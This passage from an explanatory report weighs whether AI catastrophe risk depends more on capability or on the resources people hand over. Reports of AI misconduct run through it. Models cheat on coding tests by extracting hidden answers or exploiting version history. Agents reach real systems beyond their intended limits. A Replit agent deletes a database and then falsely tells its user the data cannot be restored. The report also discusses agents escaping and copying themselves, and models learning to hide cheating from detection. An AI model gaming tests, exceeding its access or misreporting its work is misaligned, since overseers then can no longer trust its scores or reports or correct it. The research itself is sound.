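The cheating rate also depended heavily on the instructions and options the models were given. On shorter programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the software repairs, letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Opus 4.1. If GPT-5 had a fixed goal of passing tests by any means, one extra option should not have changed its behaviour so much. It seems more likely that the models had learned a habit of passing tests that clear instructions could often override. The experiment ran in a sandbox, and its worst result was broken code that received a passing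 grade.

Results on other benchmarks suggest the opposite. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between how well a model's code does on tests the model can see and on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so the differences came from weaker models failing the hidden ones. A weak programmer who honestly tried but failed to build the whole system would show the same gap, so the benchmark is poor evidence that weaker models are more inclined to cheat.

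### Cheating across generations

Cheating can also make capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

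METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people at most about a day. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

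Charts of cheating against capability are hard to interpret when testers count cheats as successes. A model that cheats more then appears more capable, so the two will rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

METR still thinks that models' limited capability currently does more than their alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. It also found the model's blatant misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

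Later models cheated less on at least one benchmark, a set of software engineering problems called SWE-Bench Pro. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models check the records of successful attempts for deliberate exploits. The table gives the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating.

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
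|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Many of the cheats used a project's version history, which contained the reference solution. Luo and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive because they did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet.

METR's worry about concealment applies less to Fable 5.1 than to Astra. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. If Fable 5.1 had only learned to hide its cheating, it would still have passed them, so it probably stopped using the exploit or could no longer reach it. Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than Sol, even though Sol had cheated on 71. Astra may have been good enough to solve those problems without cheating, but the records alone cannot rule out cheating that the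 judges missed.

If Astra did solve them honestly, it cheated less because its greater capability made cheating unnecessary. That would be reassuring for ordinary software work, but less so for tasks that models still can't solve honestly.

The direct harm a model could do in both evaluations was to produce a misleading score, which could distort decisions about whether a model is safe to release. In other tests in 2026, agents went beyond the intended limits and reached real systems. Those incidents are relevant to whether capable systems can acquire resources.

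### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A system that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models' errors look like that. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, a model that always answers B has only bias, while one that switches at random among the options has a lot of variance.

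Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but when the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half still had more inconsistent errors and about the same accuracy.

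The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

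Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 20 to 2 and variance falls from 20 to 8, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although total error falls to a quarter of its earlier level and systematic error (bias²) to a tenth. The risk in real use depends on how much systematic error remains and what it can affect.

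Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the case for the capability view is weaker, because a system can carry out a long, harmful plan only if it keeps to the plan through many steps. Such accidents would not support the resource view either, because they are malfunctions, which the question excludes.

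Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification. They separate bias into two components, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They expect the first component and the variance to shrink towards zero as capability rises, and they worry that the second would then dominate wherever the objective is badly specified. The capability view is mainly about such cases, so their results are compatible with it there.

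The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Averaging the results of E attempts reduces variance in proportion to 1/E but leaves bias unchanged. It would help with a model that errs at random, but probably not with one that regularly looks up the answer key. Averaging is also little use when a single action can do irreversible harm. The models in this study couldn't take such an action, and the worst they could do was give bad answers or write faulty code.

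### Whether developers can remove the flaws

Experiments can usefully hold a flaw fixed while capability rises, but developers try to find flaws and train them away. If they can do this quickly enough, the next, more capable generation of models won't necessarily have the same wrong goals.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program measured the result. For all ten failures, the best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

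In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full training. This suggests that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, although the audit covered only the same ten failures.

The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a model might learn to game its reward again. A failed method could do little harm beyond damaging a research copy of a model.

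The agents were optimising proxies too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Methods developed against a single benchmark also failed to generalise, so each agent had to improve results on several benchmarks at once.

Flaws are easiest to fix when they are known and several good benchmarks test for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that people find hard to check, so automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a researcher cannot test hundreds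 of fixes for those in a weekend.

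## The argument that control over resources matters more than intelligence

In most of those tests, the worst a model could do was spoil a score or a research copy, however capable it was. On the resource view, the same holds outside the laboratory, because a system can ruin only what is within its reach. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it has four steps:

1. A system can do no more harm than the things it can affect allow.
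2. People decide what it can affect, and they often do so with little regard to how competent it is.
3. Less capable systems fail more often in conditions that their designers did not foresee.
4. So the scale of the harm depends mainly on how much people hand over.

The step about unforeseen conditions is needed because we can't infer how often harm will happen from the most harm a system could do. Someone could agree that the launch program might kill millions and still expect it to work perfectly for a century.

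### Mediocre systems with wide access

Marcus stated this view plainly in 2023, writing that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He was worried about "mediocre AI", software that is unreliable but widely used and has growing access to the world. His examples were GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot. He also pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

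Much of his essay is about criminals and terrorists who might use language models for fraud or propaganda. This report's question excludes misuse, but his point about access doesn't depend on it. He also allows that future systems may be harder to control and regards today's models as a dress rehearsal for them, so he is not claiming that intelligence will never matter.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that computers are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world", whereas others feared that they would become clever enough to seize control. Melanie Mitchell quotes the line in a New York Times article, excerpted in Grunberg's *Smart*, and adds that the greatest danger is people trusting AI systems too much and giving them too much autonomy without knowing their limitations.

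Domingos's line is more a slogan than an argument. Computers have taken over only in the sense that people rely on them for many decisions, and people can often reverse the bad ones. His university's account of his views, UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), is more measured. It lists computers that misinterpret people's directions among the valid concerns about AI, and says a machine with general intelligence would need safeguards.

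### Power in place of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the idea much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's power matters, not its intelligence. Modern humans differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

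The example shows that power can grow a great deal while individual intelligence stays the same. Intelligence still mattered, because people needed it to build up the knowledge and the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the path to disaster into two causal steps: rising capability might give AI systems more power, and more power might lead to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they see these two steps as the only places to intervene. According to them, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from becoming powerful, and so concentrate on alignment, hoping that powerful systems will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and instead want to keep capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe.

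"AI as Normal Technology" recommends measures such as "least privilege", a rule from computer security under which each system gets only the access its task requires. It also recommends monitoring, fail-safes and designs that make actions reversible. It prefers these measures to having a person approve every action. In most settings, it argues, the person would approve actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

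Both sides could accept this two-step diagram. The capability view is right if capability leads to power whatever people do, since capability is then the root of the problem, but if people can reliably prevent capable systems from gaining power, the danger depends on what people allow and the resource view is right.

### Damage before people regain control

Scharre (2016) comes closer to giving the resource view a method. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compares weapons that choose their own targets with weapons that need a person's approval. It defines a system's damage potential as the harm the system could do before a person could correct it, if it began to behave wrongly.

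A system's damage potential depends partly on its task and setting. A faulty self-driving car is more dangerous than a faulty toaster, and more dangerous on a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on how long people take to regain control and how quickly the system acts before they do. For a weapon, Scharre adds the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach.

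He illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm, so they could all make the same mistake.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | Area and time | If it mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | Near one target, for about 4.5 minutes | It hits at most one, and people stop firing |
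| Harpy, a munition that circles and then dives | The weapon | A wide area, for over 2.5 hours | It hits at most one, but people may be unable to recall others in the air |
| Drone that asks permission | A person, for each strike | A wide area | One missile may go astray, and the controller can refuse further strikes |
| Drone that does not ask | The weapon | Perhaps thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours | It can keep firing until it runs out of missiles |

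In their experiments, Pan and colleagues held the environment fixed and varied the size of the network. This thought experiment does roughly the reverse. The targeting ability is fixed, and the possible damage still ranges from one radar to many. A thought experiment gives no failure rates, but the comparison is hard to dispute.

Risk also depends on how many copies of a system are deployed. People make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at the same time, but identical weapons may well do so. Fifty drones that carry four missiles each and share a flawed targeting rule could hit 200 wrong targets before running out, even if the risk from each drone on its own seemed tolerable.

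A person who can nominally intervene may not shorten the delay much. Scharre calls giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in dense traffic at highway speed an illusion of control. Automatic limits can be faster. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe, as Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out.

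Many of the failures Scharre considers are caused by software bugs or hackers and fall outside this question, but one of his examples fits it well. An armed drone patrolling a border during a crisis finds a real enemy radar and destroys it, as programmed. Its commanders wanted it to attack enemy radars only if a war had already begun. The targeting rule was a proxy for what they wanted, and the drone needed no particular intelligence to cause an international incident by following it.

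### A crude proxy with an enormous audience

Weapons like these are mostly hypothetical, but recommender systems already reach enormous numbers of people. A recommender system decides which posts a social media user sees, and in what order. Platforms can't easily measure directly whether a post is worth someone's time, so they mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. If the company only wants people to stay on the site and look at advertisements, engagement is not a misspecified goal, because the system is doing what its designers intended.

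The computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) made click-maximising algorithms a standard example in debates about AI risk. He argued that they learn to change users' preferences, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. The algorithms were simple, so on his account their vast effects came from their reach. But his example fits the view that risk grows with capability equally well, because he went on to ask what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

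Russell claims that engagement is a bad proxy and that ranking by it has changed people and politics. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets in random order.

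The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) than the recent ones. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (0.18). Judging by users' own ratings, engagement was a tolerable proxy for what they liked in most posts, but a poor one in political posts.

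A better proxy is hard to find. Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Partisanship and hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. The audit measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time, so it could not show whether the ranking had any lasting effect on people.

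Academics working with Meta looked for lasting effects on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. But it had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Another experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes studied changed measurably, including dislike of the other side and belief in false claims.

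Gauthier and colleagues thought that switching a feed's ranking off might be the wrong way to test its effects, because those effects could persist afterward. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

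| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after the ranking was switched off, which would explain why switching it off did so little. This would also make the 2020 results less reassuring, since nearly everyone in those experiments had presumably used a ranked feed for years.

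The users who started with a chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may be easier to influence than other users. Neither change had a significant effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift. Gauthier and colleagues mention an experiment in which moving hostile posts up or down within X's ranked feed did affect dislike of the other side.

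It is also unclear whether the shift on X came from a bad proxy or from the owner's wishes. A study of Twitter's ranking in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, found that it already favoured right-wing content. That makes it more plausible that the shift was a side effect of the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate choice in 2023.

Even taken at face value, the largest of these effects supports the resource view less than Russell's account suggests. A chronological feed reaches the same people as a ranked one, so the experiments hold the audience fixed and change how posts are selected. The differences therefore come from the ranking, and the feed that wasn't optimised for engagement contained less anger. Reach does multiply the ranking's effect. If a ranking changed the views of five users in a hundred, it would change half a million minds on a platform with ten million users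 and about five on a platform with a hundred. But producing an effect to multiply takes some competence at predicting what people will click on.

The experiments could also miss the most important effects, because they changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the ranking promotes such posts, users with a chronological feed will see them too, and comparing the two feeds will understate the harm. Experiments on whether people use Facebook at all, such as *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also do not separate the effects of the ranking from those of the rest of the platform.

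None of these studies measured deaths or property damage, so they provide no direct evidence that recommender systems meet even the lowest bar for catastrophe, the one in SB 53. A feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier has very little control over any one of them. To use recommender systems as proof that reach is enough to cause a catastrophe, a defender of the resource view would have to show that such small changes add up to something much worse.

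### How the premises could fail

What a system can affect sets an upper limit on the harm it can do. This is nearly true by definition, but how close the system comes to that limit often depends on its skill. Marcus's idiot needs no skill because engineers have already built the missiles. The same idiot in charge of a biology laboratory would probably do no worse than break the equipment. The resource view is therefore strongest for resources that can cause destruction with little skill, such as armed drones or the controls of a power grid, and weaker for general-purpose ones such as money or computers. The limit is also hard to determine when people act on a system's recommendations.

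The claim that people ignore competence when they hand over control is exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test under every condition they might meet. They also argue that carelessness can hurt companies in the market. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

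But the same evidence shows that simple formulas are used to make decisions with serious consequences for people. Even organisations that care about competence can misjudge it. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where misplaced trust could do the most damage.

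If people do pay attention to competence, the resource view has a different problem. They will give more resources to systems that perform well, so capability will partly determine how much a system controls.

The premise about unfamiliar conditions has the least evidence. Scharre argues that automated systems are brittle, meaning that they follow their programming even where a person would see that it no longer makes sense. More sophisticated systems can cope with a wider range of situations, as the premise requires, but he adds that operators find it harder to predict when a complex system will fail. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. That was a malfunction and not a wrong goal, but it shows that an advanced system can fail in a situation its designers could easily have foreseen.

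Rarer failures are also not necessarily less harmful overall, because each one may do far more damage. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the larger networks were the ones that left people stuck on the ramp.

The most serious objection is that a system may become able to affect more than people intended. A Harpy can't refuel itself or build another warhead, so whoever launches it knows roughly the worst it can do. A capable software agent might guess a password, talk an employee into giving it access or copy itself to another machine, and agents in several tests in 2026 reached real systems that nobody had meant them to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an agent that escaped and copied itself might cause a catastrophe even if the organisation that deployed it was small and obscure.

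They think people can contain such systems, partly because they expect that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. The case for controlling access therefore depends on a forecast about capability, the factor it was supposed to make less important. If the forecast is wrong, limits on access will hold only until the system can get around them. A system that could also hide what it was doing would give people less chance to notice and intervene. The damage it could do before they regained control would then depend on its capability as well as on the access they had given it.

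## Whether failures of modestly capable systems can reach catastrophe

Most software that controls something important can't get around the limits on its access. If such a system has a wrong goal, the harm depends on what people connected it to and how long they take to disconnect it. The resource view is right only if some of those failures would be catastrophic, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

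### Reasons to expect limited damage

The computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines threaten individual people but not humanity. In his view, AI systems tend to be expert in one narrow area and useless everywhere else. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but couldn't move the pieces. People who see a machine beat a champion assume it is clever in other ways too, so they rely on it where it has no competence. A medical program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range.

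Bundy accepts much of the resource view. He agrees that people trust incompetent systems too much and that these systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. He disagrees about how much harm these failures cause, because a narrow machine does one job and harms only the people that job affects.

This argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now. A diagnostic program then did only diagnosis. Companies now use a single language model to diagnose, write software and answer customers' complaints, so one flaw can cause trouble in many places at once.

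The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers a world that depends heavily on services such as the internet and the electrical grid, each managed by a single AI system. A bug could cause havoc, but Ngo regards this as a fairly predictable problem that society's normal mechanisms will handle, especially since many people already distrust AI and doubt its reliability.

Another reason for optimism is that simple systems don't resist correction. A badly programmed thermostat may overheat a house, but it won't stop anyone from turning it off. Ngo made a similar point in a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured objectives and people gradually lose their influence. Ngo asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace the flawed systems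 with better ones. He suggested that the systems might prevent it.

Christiano replied that people might try to solve the problem and fail, because it is very hard or because change is too fast. They might also wait so long that they no longer understand the world the systems are running. Both replies are plausible, but they concern advanced systems that are gradually given control of institutions. Christiano says that Facebook's news feed steers the world towards polarisation in roughly the way that a toaster steers it towards more toast, and he doesn't think a simple recommender poses the same threat as those systems.

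For a system that can't resist, the total damage is roughly what Scharre calls its damage potential, plus whatever follows once people are back in control:

harm ≈ (harm per minute × minutes until people stop the system) + harm that continues afterwards

Stix and colleagues define the persistence of a failure by how hard it is to prevent the system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the process it has already set off. The structural argument addresses only the first difficulty. Shutting down a system does not necessarily stop a process it has started, such as a fire.

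### Five failures

The table lists five well-documented failures. Traditional software caused four of them, so nobody can attribute the damage in those four cases to the software's intelligence.

| Case | What the software controlled | How fast the harm spread | Loss | What stopped it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | A $4.1 billion sale of stock futures | Minutes | About $1 trillion in share value, most of it back the same day | A five-second trading halt and returning buyers | A poor proxy, among other things |
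| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A firm's orders on US stock exchanges | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Staff shut the system down | Plain fault |
| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | The angle of an airliner's nose | Minutes on each flight | 346 deaths | Regulators grounded the fleet | Bad input and poor design |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software on Windows computers | 78 minutes | 8.5 million crashed computers and billions of dollars | The company withdrew the update, and staff repaired machines by hand | Plain fault |
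| Replit, July 2025 | A user's live database | One session | Records on more than 1,200 executives | The user restored the data | Unclear |

Of the five cases, the flash crash is the closest to a misspecified goal. An investment fund wanted to sell its futures without disturbing the market. Its program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and it is usually a decent one. That afternoon, though, fast automated traders were passing the same contracts among themselves, so volume soared while few buyers wanted to hold any. The program responded by selling faster. US regulators later reported that it finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken over five hours.

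The program was not the only cause. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which counts as misuse. Prices recovered without anyone correcting the program. An exchange's automatic halt stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices rose while the program kept selling. Exchanges then cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

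Regulators responded to the flash crash with new price limits for individual stocks, as Ngo would predict. But in August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds still fell far below the value of the shares they held. Ordinary institutions did learn from the crash, but only afterward and not completely. Bundy cites the flash crash as a sign of how vulnerable society is to the collapse of a financial system run by very fast, competing and secretive programs.

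The failure at Knight Capital, a trading firm, came from a faulty software installation rather than a wrong goal. Engineers installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the firm no longer used, and the new orders accidentally switched it on. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer register that earlier ones were complete. Staff noticed quickly but misjudged the cause and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. Even if a simple system does not resist correction, people under pressure can misdiagnose the problem and apply the wrong fix.

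The 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. It is more natural to call the cause a bad input, made deadly by a design that relied so heavily on it. One could also call it a misspecified goal, by the standard that makes the launch program's radar match a proxy for an attack.

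The damage here continued after people noticed the problem. The pilots could tell at once that the nose was dropping. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and 157 people died in the second crash more than four months later.

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of its customers' computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive a repair, so people had to fix them one at a time. The update had no objective and made no decisions. It did so much damage because every machine received the same file and failed in the same way.

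The AI agent mentioned earlier that deleted a database against its user's instructions was a coding agent sold by Replit. Either a wrong goal or a lapse would explain the deletion. The agent then falsely told the user that he couldn't restore the data. This is worrying for the structural argument, because bad information can delay a correction even if nothing in the system is trying to prevent one.

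### Where the record stops

Each 737 MAX crash easily meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The CrowdStrike outage is harder to classify. The insurer Parametrix estimated large US companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion, but most of that was lost business, and the only financial losses the law counts are property damage. The Knight Capital and Replit failures fall short under any reading of the law.

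None of the five reached the thresholds in Anthropic's 2023 policy, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, unless we count losses in share value that were mostly recovered by the end of the afternoon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses an even higher standard, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. The two air crashes would have had to kill about ten thousand times as many people to meet it, and the five cases fall even further short of the standard that requires permanent harm.

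Stix and colleagues offer another way to see the gap. They divide failures of control into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold in a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least that much.

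The Replit database incident is a deviation on this scale. By cost alone, the CrowdStrike outage would count as bounded, and so would the 737 MAX crisis, which Boeing expected in early 2020 to cost it more than $18 billion. But neither involved AI in the sense Stix and colleagues mean, and they know of no AI incident large enough to count as bounded. In the literature they reviewed, they found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, of which eight were bounded and four strict. The estimates range from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and the highest is roughly a hundred thousand times the CrowdStrike estimate.

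The scale measures severity in money, so a day of cancelled flights can rank near two crashes that killed 346 people. Stix and colleagues grant that money may not be a perfect measure. They also use the same cost estimate for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. As a result, the scale can't distinguish an enormous failure that someone halts in a minute from a slower one that nobody can halt, which is the difference that matters for simple systems.

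Still, the record supports Bundy up to a point. Decades of automation have produced failures that killed hundreds of people or cost billions of dollars, but nothing close to the end of civilisation. However, past accidents are evidence only about the resources that people have already handed over to automated systems. If nobody has let software launch missiles, the accident record can't show whether doing so would be safe.

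### Nuclear warning and command

Bundy makes an exception for weapons of mass destruction. He thinks a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were foolish enough to let it fire such weapons. In his view, they came close in 1983, when Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch and lasers would destroy them before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have approved each decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was meant to prevent.

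Bundy's group had evidence for this. A rising moon and a flock of geese had each set off earlier warning systems, and a person had been there to stop any retaliation. When the group met scientists from the UK Ministry of Defence, the scientists admitted they agreed. The programme later became less dangerous.

Ngo could claim this as a success for ordinary institutions, since experts foresaw the problem and the plan changed. But with his exception included, Bundy's position is that dumb machines are no threat to humanity as long as people don't put them in charge of things that could destroy it, which is very close to the resource view.

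A false alarm on 26 September 1983 shows how a person can catch a machine's error. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report wrong. He thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

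Given the same data as Petrov, the launch program would have launched. Its rule was to launch whenever the satellite system reported an attack with high confidence, and the system did so because it used a bright flare as a proxy for a missile, which failed in this case. The episode doesn't show that the world was one decision away from nuclear war, because Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for better evidence even if he had reported an attack.

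This case doesn't fit a simple version of either view. The danger came from the weapons that might have been launched in response to the system's warning, as the resource view would suggest. But a more capable system with the same control over resources might have been safer, because it might have recognized, as Petrov did, that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles.

It also shows why the structural argument fails for nuclear weapons. Someone could switch off the launch program without any resistance a minute after it fired a ballistic missile, but the missile can't be recalled. The other side may retaliate before it learns that the launch was a mistake. Almost all of the harm would come after people had regained control of the software.

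In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out the launch program in principle, and a joint commitment by two nuclear powers is valuable. But the commitment is political, with no way to check whether either side keeps it, and Russia was not part of it. The statement also doesn't cover in detail the systems that warn and advise the person who decides.

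### Language models in simulated crises

An AI adviser is effectively in charge if officials carry out its proposals with little thought. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models, all now old, would behave in that position.

In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 days. Every day each copy could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from disarmament and trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences. They ran every model ten times in each of three scenarios, including one with no initial conflict.

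All five models escalated at some point. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons in 0.2% of its actions and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4-Base chose a nuclear action 7% of the time. It is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one explanation, it wrote that many countries have nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it."

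The two versions of GPT-4 controlled the same imaginary arsenals and presumably had similar abilities, so neither capability nor resource control easily explains why they behaved differently. The training that shaped their behavior seems to have mattered more. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4-Base also received a shorter history of events. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that different prompts could change the results.

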